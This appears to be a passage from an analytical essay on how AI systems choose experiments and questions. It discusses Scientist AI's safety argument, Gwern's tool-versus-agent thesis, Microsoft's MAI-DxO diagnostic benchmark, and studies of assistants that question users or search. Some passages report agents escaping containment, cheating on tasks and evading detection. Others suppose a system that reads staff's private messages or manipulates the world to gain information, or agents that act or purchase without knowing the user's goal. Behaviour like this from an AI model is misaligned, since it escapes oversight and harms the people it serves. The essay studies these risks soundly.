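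Suppose a generator can choose among 10,000 experiments. The estimator correctly gives 9,999 of them 0.1 bits each, but mistakenly gives 5 bits to the last one, which is worthless. A generator that always picked the highest estimate would propose the worthless experiment every time, while one that sampled in proportion to the estimates would propose it about 0.5 per cent of the time. Sampling limits the damage from a single error, though it would help much less if the estimator overrated a whole class of experiments.

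Other kinds of misconduct produce real information. For example, secretly reading the reservoir staff's private messages might reveal a great deal about how they operate the spillway. An exclusion for tampering would not cover this, because the messages would be genuine, so the harm check would have to catch it.

The remedy also has a technical difficulty. If the data rule out the condition a probability depends on, the probability is undefined and the training objective allows any answer. A hypothetical world in which the AI has no effect must therefore remain consistent with the records. Bengio and colleagues propose rejecting questions whose premises are impossible or extremely improbable, particularly when harm could result.

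The separation also depends on who chooses and performs the experiments. Scientist AI's designers acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next, doing it, and feeding the observations back in. The research cycle has the same form. While people choose and perform the experiments, they can stop the cycle at any point. If robots carried out every proposal that passed the harm check, the whole system would be an agent that seeks information, even though the predictor inside it would not be one.

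In their 2026 argument, Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to search, query databases and run code. They say that any learned component that selects tools should get credit for lowering the training loss, not for its effects on the world. This rule works well for calculation. If the predictor outputs 0.4 where the records imply 0.3, a flood simulation might bring its answer closer to 0.3, and the component that chose to run the simulation would earn credit.

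The rule works less well for encouraging observation. If the predictor already outputs 0.3, its loss on that question is zero and a gauge can't lower it. A component scored this way therefore has a reason to calculate but little reason to measure the river. To make it seek measurements, developers would have to reward something else, such as information gain or accuracy on what actually happens. Rewarding accuracy on outcomes would bring back the incentive to request a release of water, this time in the scaffold.

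### What the safety argument covers

Bengio and colleagues assume that serious harm would require many coordinated errors by the predictor. They group predictors by training loss and argue that dangerous ones are rare in every group before training starts. Their theorem is

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group at the start, and C is the most by which training multiplies that share. Consequence-invariant training is their reason for expecting C to be small, because nothing in the process points towards the dangerous predictors.

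Bengio and colleagues illustrate how rare such predictors could be with a mental health chatbot whose messages are checked for safety by a predictor. The chatbot could severely harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The caveat matters because a single false belief, such as that flattery never harms anybody, could produce thousands of these errors at once. They also concede that nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors could refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not prove it.

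LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the check on released answers with a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the procedure a 55 per cent chance of working, but estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns "noprediction". The check compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, and assumes that silence is the cautious option. Withholding a flood warning, however, would be risky. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis.

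The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes due to missing data or computing power, deliberate misuse, malicious questions, or interactions between several predictors. It also doesn't cover agents built around the predictor, including a fully automated version of the research cycle. The paper states what sorting facts from claims must achieve but doesn't supply a finished method. It also assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer what the predictor does after release. This is a large assumption for the choice of experiments, since an experiment generator's purpose is to influence which data exist.

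### Gwern's case for systems that choose their data

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that passive "tool AIs" will lose to active "agent AIs". A tool AI only supplies information for people to act on, as a map application suggests a route. The argument is partly economic, since customers want to reach their destination and directions are only a substitute. Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent, and so better even at answering questions, because the skills an AI uses to choose actions can also help it choose what to study, how long to think about it and what data to collect next.

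Gwern offers a short proof that an agent can't do worse than a tool. An agent can always become a tool by declining to act, so it can match a tool where actions are useless and beat it where they help. Good's theorem about free evidence has the same structure. Gwern's proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless and a long enough future to benefit from exploring. The proof compares the two systems' performance and leaves out any harm the agent does while exploring.

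Many of the examples come from statistics. Researchers who check a medical trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would need. In a "multi-armed bandit" problem, an experimenter repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. An experimenter who adapts to the results loses less along the way and identifies the best option more reliably.

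Adapting helps because some quantities are harder to measure than others. Suppose the water company can split 100 readings between two streams to estimate the average flow of each. The second stream's flow has three times the standard deviation of the first's, so if a single reading of the first has a variance of 1, a reading of the second has a variance of 9. An even split gives a total variance of 1/50 + 9/50 = 0.2, while taking 25 readings from the first and 75 from the second gives 1/25 + 9/75 = 0.16. The company can find the better split only by looking at early readings before it plans the rest. Gwern reports that good designs can improve on an even split by 50 per cent or more.

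The gain can be far larger in "active learning", where a system asks for the examples it expects to learn most from. Suppose a valve opens at some unknown pressure between 0 and 100. An engineer who always tests the middle of the remaining range can find that pressure to within 1 unit in seven tests, while testing at random pressures would take on the order of 100 tests. In the best cases, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the precision required.

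Gwern also argues that records of human activity leave out the most instructive failures, because experts avoid them. A passive system trained on the records of a company that always opens its spillway after heavy rain might be safe in that it takes no actions, but still give very bad advice about an unusual storm.

Most of the statistical examples require only that someone choose the next test based on the last result. Scientist AI can do this because its generator proposes the most informative tests most often and it updates its theories with each new result. The examples are a stronger objection to an oracle that has only a stored archive. Gwern's better argument against Scientist AI is that waiting for human approval slows it down. If approval takes up half of each cycle, making everything else instantaneous can only double the speed.

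How much approval slows the work depends on how long the test takes. If a cell culture takes 100 hours and approval takes one, removing approval saves about 1 per cent of the time. If a program takes a second to test and approval takes a minute, removing approval makes the cycle 61 times as fast. Zitnik (2026) draws a similar contrast in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. In mathematics and program search, systems can generate and score huge numbers of candidates because checking each one takes almost no resources, whereas biomedical tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. Zitnik suggests that scientists choose which experiments to pursue while AI keeps reviewing the hypotheses against the results, which is close to the division of labour in Scientist AI.

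### Static data and the agents of 2026

Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict human moves and reached professional level. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions no human player had reached. Gwern counts this as a success for agents. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues cited the same history in support of their own design, because AlphaGo generated the extra games from known rules without interacting with the outside world.

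Both readings are fair, and the difference matters for experiments. Self-play worked because the rules of Go are complete and exact, so a simulated game is a real game. The water company's model of its hills is incomplete and inexact. By simulating the dye test a million times, the company can learn how informative the test would be, but the simulations can't show whether the channel exists.

A common reply to Gwern is that modern language models got most of their ability from predicting static data. Developers used about 99.9 per cent of the computing power for a model like GPT-3.5 to train it to predict a fixed body of text, and a little further training made it a useful chatbot. This is good evidence that a passive system can learn a great deal, but weaker evidence that it can discover things nobody has recorded, because the text already contained the results of millions of experiments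 that people had chosen and performed.

Training on static data doesn't guarantee a passive predictor either. Gwern thought the danger of agents arising inside tools was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. LawZero hopes to avoid this problem by recording human statements as things people said, so that the predictor explains them instead of imitating them.

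Companies have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, to build their best models. By 2026 these models routinely search the web, run code and carry out long tasks as agents. The economic half of Gwern's prediction has therefore held up well. The other half is harder to judge, because the models also learned from huge static datasets, and we can't tell by comparing whole systems how much of their ability came from choosing their own data.

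The newer training has produced some of the behaviour that LawZero wants to avoid. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to evade detection. These incidents show that active systems can be dangerous, but they don't show that a predictor trained LawZero's way would be as capable as those systems.

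Experimental feedback can also serve two purposes that are easy to confuse. Zitnik argues that AI scientists need to learn over time from sparse, delayed and noisy test results. Training can remain consequence-invariant if a result enters a later dataset as a record of what happened to some cells, but not if the result is used to reward the model for proposing a successful experiment, because the model is then learning from the consequences of its own outputs.

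### Objections to Scientist AI

One published criticism is that the predictor could never learn what causes what without acting. If two events always occur together, either could cause the other, or both could have a common cause, and more data of the same kind won't show which explanation is right. Defenders answer that a system can use reasonable assumptions, for instance that causes come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The 2026 framework includes the first of these assumptions.

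The objection is strongest where nobody has intervened and the assumptions don't settle the question. In those cases Scientist AI relies on its experiment generator, so it depends on people being willing to run the experiments. An institution that used only the predictor, because that was the part with a safety argument, would have no way to answer the objection.

Other critics worry about what users would do with the output. If asked how to cure cancer, an honest predictor might give a high probability of success to a plan that involves building a powerful agent. Bengio and colleagues accepted in 2025 that requests for plans could bring back the dangers of agents, and they rely on the harm check to prevent this. The check would have to predict the effects of an agent that might be more capable than the check.

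Critics also objected that predictions about a world in which the AI's answers have no effect will be wrong about the world in which people use those answers. An election forecast that everyone reads, for example, could be much less accurate. The 2026 version partly meets this objection because its scaffold searches for answers that remain correct after publication. However, the scaffold must then sometimes choose which of several futures to bring about.

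The last criticism is that the approach may arrive too late, because the leading models advance so quickly and cost so much to match. The podcast host Rob Wiblin reports this worry among critics in his introduction to an interview with Bengio recorded in April 2026, along with their doubts that the approach would be technically sound in practice. Bengio believes that the same predictor can be turned into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The 2026 theorem does not cover such an agent, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as current research.

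## MAI-DxO: a diagnostic system that orders tests at a price

Microsoft's MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator) is in much the same position as the reservoir oracle. It has to answer one question, what disease a patient has, and most of the evidence has a price. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) introduced it together with SDBench, a benchmark in which doctors or AI systems work through simulated cases.

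Microsoft built MAI-DxO by giving instructions to an existing language model, not by training one to maximize a score. Its requests therefore show what a model does when told to diagnose carefully and cheaply, and a model trained only for accuracy might make different requests.

SDBench's original 304 cases come from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series whose cases are chosen for their difficulty and teaching value. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. At every turn, the doctor or AI system can ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. For example, it returns results for a complete blood count but not for "blood work", which is too vague.

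If the file contains no result for a test, the gatekeeper makes up one that fits the rest of the case. In early trials it replied "not available", which hinted that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. A third model scores the diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

A visit costs $300 and covers every question up to the next test order, which encourages a long interview before the first test. Most test prices come from a large American health system's 2023 price list.

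### Five roles and a budget

A single language model plays a panel of five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis lists the three likeliest diseases and revises their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best distinguish between the leading candidates.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could refute it.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.
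- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests, or gives a diagnosis if its certainty exceeds a threshold. In the budgeted version, a separate language model call estimates the price of each test and the running total, and the panel can then cancel tests. Another version runs several panels in parallel and has one more panel choose among their diagnoses. The total cost of this version includes every test that any panel ordered, counting duplicates once.

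Researchers have built programs for step-by-step diagnosis since the 1960s, using explicit probabilities and decision theory. Nori and colleagues say these programs never spread widely because experts had to supply detailed figures linking findings to diseases. MAI-DxO relies on a language model's judgement instead.

### One case from first question to diagnosis

Nori and colleagues ran a case on 26 June 2025, the day the journal published it, and published the full transcript. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened soft tissue around her heart and at the back of her abdomen.

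The system began with three rounds of five questions. The answers showed that she had been very thirsty, and that eight days earlier she had started a drug for a hormone disorder that causes heavy urination. Asking about recent scans also gave the system the findings of two CT scans and an MRI at no charge. The scans showed thickened tissue around both kidneys and the aorta.

The panel now had three candidate diagnoses. It ranked IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, first; Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues, second; and lymphoma third. It ordered a blood test for the antibody IgG4, which it called decisive and inexpensive, along with routine blood tests and two markers of inflammation. The IgG4 level was normal, so the panel moved Erdheim-Chester disease to first and IgG4-related disease to last.

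The system's second order was for a needle biopsy of the tissue near the kidney, X-rays of the leg bones and a test of the biopsy for a particular mutation. All three results pointed to Erdheim-Chester disease. The system gave that diagnosis and then received an automatic prompt to confirm it or order more tests. It ordered none and repeated the diagnosis, which was correct.

The case is less impressive than it looks because the gatekeeper made up three of the six test results: the IgG4 level, the biopsy report and the X-rays. Its file included the correct diagnosis, so the results it made up may have been clearer than a real laboratory's. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis. But they looked mainly for hints and premature disclosures, so they may have missed results that were unrealistically clear.

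### What a price changes

The 2025 results show how much the bill depended on the instructions. Every AI system in this table used o3, a model from OpenAI.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with a simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |
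| Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |

The five-role panel cut the bill by two-fifths, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prices. The simple prompt for o3 included an instruction to ask for enough "to reach a diagnosis" and didn't mention cost, whereas MAI-DxO's instructions changed several things at once. Comparing MAI-DxO with and without a budget is more informative because the model and the five roles stay the same. The budget halved the bill and lowered accuracy by two percentage points, or about six cases out of 304. If that small difference is not due to chance, the system without a budget spent about $117,000 more for each additional correct diagnosis.

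Nori and colleagues report the dollar cost of the AI systems' orders but not the number of tests, so the savings could come from fewer tests, cheaper ones or both. The physicians averaged 7.2 tests and 6.6 questions per case.

In one case, MAI-DxO saved money by asking a question before ordering any tests. A patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. With the simple prompt, o3 identified antibiotic poisoning as a possible cause, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. MAI-DxO considered poisons available in the hospital and asked about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted test confirmed it. The total cost was $795.

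After reading a variety of cases in which the two systems disagreed, Nori and colleagues concluded that plain o3 "seemed to lack a theory of information value". It ordered tests that were reasonable for the diseases under consideration, rather than those that would remove the most uncertainty per dollar. This is their impression, and they did not measure it.

A low bill can also result from poor judgement. Among the models given the simple prompt, those that spent more tended to be more accurate. The weaker ones spent less because they considered too few diseases, and so never ordered the tests that would have revealed the right one.

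### When another test is worth buying

Suppose a patient has disease A with probability 0.9 and disease B with probability 0.1, and the hospital values a correct diagnosis at $10,000. A $50 blood test is right 80 per cent of the time and a $300 biopsy is right 95 per cent of the time, whichever disease the patient has. The two tests' errors are independent.

| Plan | Chance of a correct diagnosis | Average price | Gain over no testing, minus the price |
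|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 90% | $0 | $0 |
| Blood test only | 90% | $50 | −$50 |
| Biopsy only | 95% | $300 | $200 |
| Both at once | 96.7% | $350 | $320 |
| Blood test, then a biopsy only if it suggests B | 96.7% | $128 | $542 |

The blood test is useless by itself, because even a result that suggests B raises the probability of B only to 0.31, which leaves A as the diagnosis. But it shows who needs a biopsy. If the blood test suggests A, a biopsy can't change the diagnosis, because even a biopsy result that suggests B would bring the probability of B only to 0.35. If the blood test suggests B, a biopsy raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from 69 to 95 per cent, and is worth about $2,577 before subtracting its price.

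The last plan leads to the same diagnoses as ordering both tests at once, for little more than a third of the price. Nori and colleagues found a similar pattern on the 56 most recent cases. MAI-DxO got 83.9 per cent right whether it made requests one at a time or in batches, but the tests cost $3,991 per case one at a time and $5,084 in batches. The researchers still used batches for the main results, because a real patient would rather give blood once than wait for each result before the next draw.

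MAI-DxO follows this kind of rule only roughly. It stops when its certainty passes a threshold, whereas a value-of-information rule stops when no affordable test, or series of tests, could improve the decision enough to justify its price. Under that rule, a panel that was 70 per cent sure should stop if no test on the price list could change its decision, and a panel that was 95 per cent sure should continue if a cheap test could reveal a fatal mistake. The automatic prompt at the end also invites tests that might "confirm" the diagnosis, but a test that could only confirm it has no value under the rule.

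The transcript shows both good and doubtful orders. The IgG4 test was cheap and changed the panel's ranking of diagnoses. The panel added the routine blood count as a safety net, not to separate its three candidate diagnoses. It approved the biopsy under a standing rule that such a diagnosis needs tissue, and ordered the leg X-rays at the same time. The X-rays could matter only if the biopsy result was unclear, so the panel could have waited for that result before ordering them. The mutation test was easier to justify because, as the panel noted, its result would guide treatment.

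SDBench gives little credit for that last reason, because it scores the diagnosis and not the treatment. If diseases A and B had the same treatment and outlook, telling them apart would not help the patient, but SDBench would still reward the system for ordering the biopsy.

### The 2026 study

Microsoft published a larger evaluation in *Science* on 22 October 2026. It used the 304 difficult cases and a second set of more typical emergency department cases, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues, in *SDBench*, the benchmark's website, describe as adapted from anonymized hospital records. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results:

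| | Difficult cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians | 36% with references, 22% without | 47% |

The physicians' use of references addresses part of an earlier criticism. In the 2025 study, 21 generalists worked without search engines or other outside sources, since they might have found the published cases online. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that real doctors have textbooks and colleagues, and that 21 was too few for broad conclusions. Textbooks and online references raised the physicians' score by 14 points in 2026, but the physicians still worked alone. The study didn't include the specialists or teams who would normally handle cases this difficult.

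Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, reports that the system's investigations also cost less than the physicians'. According to EconoTimes, a version designed to save money got 81 per cent of the difficult cases right at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

*Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, separates the panel's contribution from the underlying model's. On the difficult cases, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9 per cent with a simple prompt, at about $8,400 per case. The panel raised accuracy by about four points and saved roughly $3,000. With the newer GPT-5.5, the panel raised accuracy from 72 to almost 87 per cent at a slightly lower cost.

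The panel saved a lot of money on the difficult cases, but on the emergency cases it made little difference to accuracy or cost with either model. Perhaps typical cases like these offer fewer tempting but useless tests, so a model without the panel wastes less money.

### What a price in dollars leaves out

Nori and colleagues put a price on tests partly to discourage indiscriminate scans and biopsies. They use price as a rough stand-in for other burdens, and acknowledge that a practical system would also have to account for risk, discomfort, delay and whether a test is available nearby.

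A test's price can be a poor guide to its harm. In the example with diseases A and B, suppose one biopsy in 100 causes a serious bleed, and the hospital would pay $40,000 to prevent one. This adds an expected harm of $400 to each biopsy. Performing a biopsy on every patient then loses $200 per patient instead of gaining $200. Starting with the blood test still gains about $438 per patient, because only 26 in 100 go on to have a biopsy.

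Suppose a patient takes a blood thinner, which raises the risk of a bleed to one in 15. The expected harm is $2,667, more than the biopsy is worth to this patient even after a blood test that suggests B. The biopsy still costs $300, so a system that considered only the price would order it. To prevent this, the hospital would have to add a charge for harm that varied by patient.

False alarms can also harm people, but SDBench cannot measure them on the difficult cases because none of those patients is healthy or has only a harmless complaint. If one person in 100 has a disease and a test is right 95 per cent of the time, about 84 per cent of positive results are wrong, and each wrong result may lead to a biopsy. A testing strategy that scores well when every patient is seriously ill could therefore do a lot of harm in a general clinic.

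The tests also don't affect the simulated patients, so a causal diagram of the benchmark would have no arrow from the test to the disease. When MAI-DxO ordered a needle biopsy close to the woman's kidney, the biopsy couldn't make her bleed, and her disease didn't progress while the laboratory prepared the result. The system therefore has an incentive to gather information but no way to directly control what it diagnoses, whereas the reservoir oracle could make its question easier by asking for a release of water.

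In real medicine, experiments and treatments can overlap. Doctors sometimes give a patient steroids both as a treatment and to see whether the symptoms improve. If the patient turns out to have lymphoma, the steroids may temporarily shrink the tumour and make a later biopsy harder to interpret.

Microsoft plans to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to Сизов, patients will receive their usual care, and those who consent will also talk to MAI-DxO so that researchers can compare its recommendations with the doctors'. The doctors will still decide which tests to order.

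## Assistants that question people, open files and search the web

MAI-DxO worked from a price list, and one of its five roles was to veto wasteful tests. Most assistants built from language models have neither a price list nor such a role. They choose whether to question the user, open a file or search the web without being told the value of one more question. To test whether they choose well, researchers have to calculate that value independently and compare the assistant's choices with it.

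### Facts that change the plan

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and rostering nurses. The language model receives a short request and records that omit some of the day's facts, which an operator knows. The model can question the operator and run optimization software before it submits a plan, and a program then scores the plan against all the facts.

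In one task, the model has to plan door-to-door rides with two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 can return as late as 11:40, but the operator knows that it must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. Most tasks include decoys like this. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing.

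A plan has a loss of 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise the loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. Tang and colleagues value each hidden fact by the loss that comes from not knowing it:

A plan's worst-case loss is the larger of its loss if the fact holds and its loss if it does not. Δ is the smallest worst-case loss of any plan.

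Suppose a van's shortest route is 100 km but crosses a bridge that may be closed, and a 120 km detour avoids the bridge. The short route has a loss of 1 if the bridge is closed. The detour always works, but it is 20 per cent longer than necessary if the bridge is open. The detour is therefore the safest plan, and Δ is 0.2. A closed bridge that is on neither route has a Δ of 0.

This measure doesn't account for how likely the fact is, so it can exaggerate the value of asking about unlikely problems. If the bridge is closed one day in 100, a driver who always takes the short route has an expected loss of only 0.01. Asking can't save more than that on average, but Δ is still 0.2.

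Bad news can also be useless if it doesn't change the best decision. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend the same, so its Δ is 0. The true price of maltose changes the best blend and has a Δ of 0.093. A fact's value also depends on what else the model knows. The early return of vehicle 1 has a Δ of 0.353 for a planner who knows only the records, but 0.007 for one who knows everything else. A 25-minute limit on each ride has a Δ of 0 for the first planner and 0.141 for the second.

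Tang and colleagues asked 19 people to play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43 per cent of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. An ordinary language model playing the operator left it out only 7 per cent of the time, which made the planner's job easier. The researchers therefore built a simulated operator that imitated the people's habits and used it to test four models.

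| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not work | Useful facts learned | Decoys learned | Loss of first plan | Loss if told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

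GPT-6.1 Sol could solve nearly all the problems once it had the facts, so most of its losses came from facts it hadn't found. Asking more questions did not help on larger problems. On 17 tasks with many named flights, ships or clients, it asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37 per cent of the useful facts and 39 per cent of the decoys.

Letting the models revise a rejected plan up to twice reduced their average losses to between 0.42 and 0.62. Even GLM-5.3 Flash improved, though it had asked almost no questions. A rejection is evidence that something is wrong, and a model gets it without having to ask. In real work, however, a driver following the first plan may already have gone to the wrong place before anyone rejects it.

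Even an ideal questioner would learn some decoys, because a question can be worth asking even if the answer turns out not to matter. Before asking, it can't know that vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40 rather than by 9:00, a deadline that might have changed the plan. But the models could have used their optimization software to check in advance which deadlines would upset their plans. Tang and colleagues suggest ranking questions this way. The models' preference for useful facts was weak and vanished on the larger tasks, which is far short of what such a ranking should achieve.

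### When to ask, and what

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave language models an explicit rule for when to ask questions. The model estimates the value of information for each question by simulating the possible answers. If no question's value outweighs the burden of asking it, the model stops asking and acts.

For example, suppose a patient has one of two diseases, with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, and a correct diagnosis earns 10 points. Guessing the likelier disease earns 7 points on average, so a question that reveals the disease is worth 3 points. In an animal guessing game with the same odds, where a correct guess earns 1 point, such a question is worth 0.3 points. If each question deducts 0.5 points, the model should ask about the disease but guess the animal. A model that asked whenever it was less than 80 per cent sure would ask in both cases.

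Dong and colleagues tried their rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand. Telling the models to ask when necessary worked less consistently.

The rule did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. In a combined game of animals and diseases, Gemini scored 5.01 with the rule at a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10, it scored 1.38 with the rule, against 2.28 for the best alternative. At 0.20, it scored −0.96 with the rule, whereas it would have scored 0 by asking nothing. Gemini was evidently asking questions that were worth less than the penalty. Errors in its probabilities might explain this, because choosing the question with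 the highest estimated value favours questions whose estimates are too high. Scientist AI's experiment generator faces the same problem with its estimates of information gain.

Dong and colleagues supplied the questions in advance, so their experiments mainly tested when to ask. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, also studied what to ask, using a version of the board game Battleship. A captain looks for ships hidden on an 8-by-8 grid. On each turn, the captain either shoots at a square or asks a yes-or-no question of a partner who can see the whole board. The captain can ask up to 15 questions and take up to 40 shots.

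The researchers added a program that chooses among questions proposed by the language model. It generates many boards that fit everything known so far and works out how each question would divide them. A question that splits the boards evenly has the greatest expected information gain. If the partner answers wrongly one time in ten, that maximum is 0.531 bits, while a question whose true answer the captain is already 90 per cent sure of has an expected gain of only 0.211 bits.

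Without the program, 18.5 per cent of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6 per cent of GPT-4o's could not have provided any information. The program cut these shares to 0.2 and 1.2 per cent. But the better questions barely improved the models' shooting accuracy, which rose by between 0.021 and 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The large improvement came when the program also used its simulated boards to choose the shots and to decide when to ask. Llama-4-Scout's score then rose from 0.367 to 0.764, above the 0.716 that GPT-5 achieved without the program, at about 1 per cent of GPT-5's cost. Good's theorem assumes that a decision maker responds correctly to the evidence, but the weaker models had often got good answers and then shot at the wrong squares.

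GPT-5 gained no significant benefit from the program's choice of questions or shots. Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already do something equivalent internally. Like the 42 people who played the game, GPT-5 asked about eight questions and saved some for later. The weaker models tended to use all 15 at the beginning.

Training can also teach a small model to choose good questions. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate a program that always asks the question with the highest expected information gain. The model's success rate on a puzzle about hidden logic circuits rose from 0 to 93 per cent, and the average number of attempts it needed in a word-guessing game fell from 32 to 3.4. But when the researchers left one of their three kinds of task out of the training, the model showed little of the skill on that task.

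### Acting without knowing the goal

Asking what the goal is should often be more useful than asking about any detail. Liu, Lin and colleagues took half-finished tasks from three simulated environments and replaced the user's instruction with "xxxx" (*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, 2026). The models could still see what they had done so far and which actions were available, and the prompt explicitly allowed them to ask for clarification.

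GPT-5.6 Sol acted without asking in 81.3 per cent of its responses in a simulated household, 94.6 per cent in a simulated online shop and 36.7 per cent in an environment of simple science tasks. The four other models, all from Chinese developers, usually acted too. In some responses, a model noted that the instruction was missing and went ahead anyway.

GPT-5.6 Sol acted much more often when the next step was obvious from the scene. In the household, if it had just picked up an object and walked to a shelf, the obvious step was to put the object on the shelf. In situations like this, it acted 99.7 per cent of the time. When it still had to choose an object or a destination, it acted 28.9 per cent of the time. An obvious next step is not evidence of what the user wants, since the user may have wanted the object on the desk.

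Acting is sometimes defensible here. Opening a drawer does little harm and may reveal something, and a model that sees "xxxx" might reasonably doubt that anyone will reply. Acting is harder to defend in the online shop, because the step suggested on the page may be a purchase.

Liu, Lin and colleagues suspect that training is part of the cause. A model learning from recorded examples can predict the next action either by checking the instruction or by continuing the pattern of the previous steps, and training rewards both equally. To test this, they kept the scene the same but gave the model a new instruction that made the recorded action wrong. For example, the recorded action might be selecting a blue shirt when the new instruction asked for a red one. In most settings, the longer they had trained a model, the more often it repeated the recorded action, even though every training example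 had included a complete instruction.

### Files and searches that add little

Forecasting is closer to an oracle's work. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how real AI training runs would turn out. For each of the benchmark's 682 runs, the forecaster sees the run's settings, a description, extracts from the code and the first fifth of a curve that tracks the progress of the model being trained. It then predicts the rest of the curve. A skill score of 0 means the forecast was no better than repeating the last value shown, and 1 means it was perfect.

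The researchers tested the same model in three ways on 250 of these questions. In the first, it read everything in a single prompt and then answered. In the second, it worked for up to twenty turns in a sandbox (an isolated computer), where it opened the same material as files and ran its own calculations. In the third, it had the same sandbox and could also search for papers and code.

On fine-tuning runs, in which developers train an existing model further, Claude Opus 5 gained 0.09 of skill from the sandbox and 0.11 from the sandbox with search. On other runs, its skill stayed within 0.07 of the single answer's. GPT-5.6 Sol gained nothing, and in the sandbox it lost 0.06 on fine-tuning runs. The sandbox cost 2 to 5 times as much as a single answer, and the sandbox with search cost 4 to 18 times as much. For search to be worthwhile, a buyer would have to value Claude's extra 0.11 at the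 price of 3 to 17 additional single answers.

Records of similar runs helped far more. GPT-5.6 Sol's error fell by 39 per cent when Zhao and colleagues put the complete curves of the three most similar past runs into the prompt. They had 1,726 past runs to choose from, so a close match was usually available. With only 17, the error fell by 10 per cent, which could be chance. In a small pilot, an agent that could work through such curves at length did no better than a model that read them once.

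The contrast makes sense in terms of the value of information. The files in the sandbox held the same material as the prompt, so opening them allowed more calculation but added little new evidence. Search could have added new evidence, but the researchers filtered out anything from the run's own project because it might have contained the ending. The result therefore doesn't show that search is useless for forecasts in general. It suggests that an oracle in this position should request the archive of old runs before requesting more time.

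The models' existing knowledge could sometimes replace an experiment. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models. In some runs, a change to the code took effect only after the part of the training curve that the forecasters saw. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end better in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at the time was right in 46 per cent of pairs.

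### Too many searches and too few

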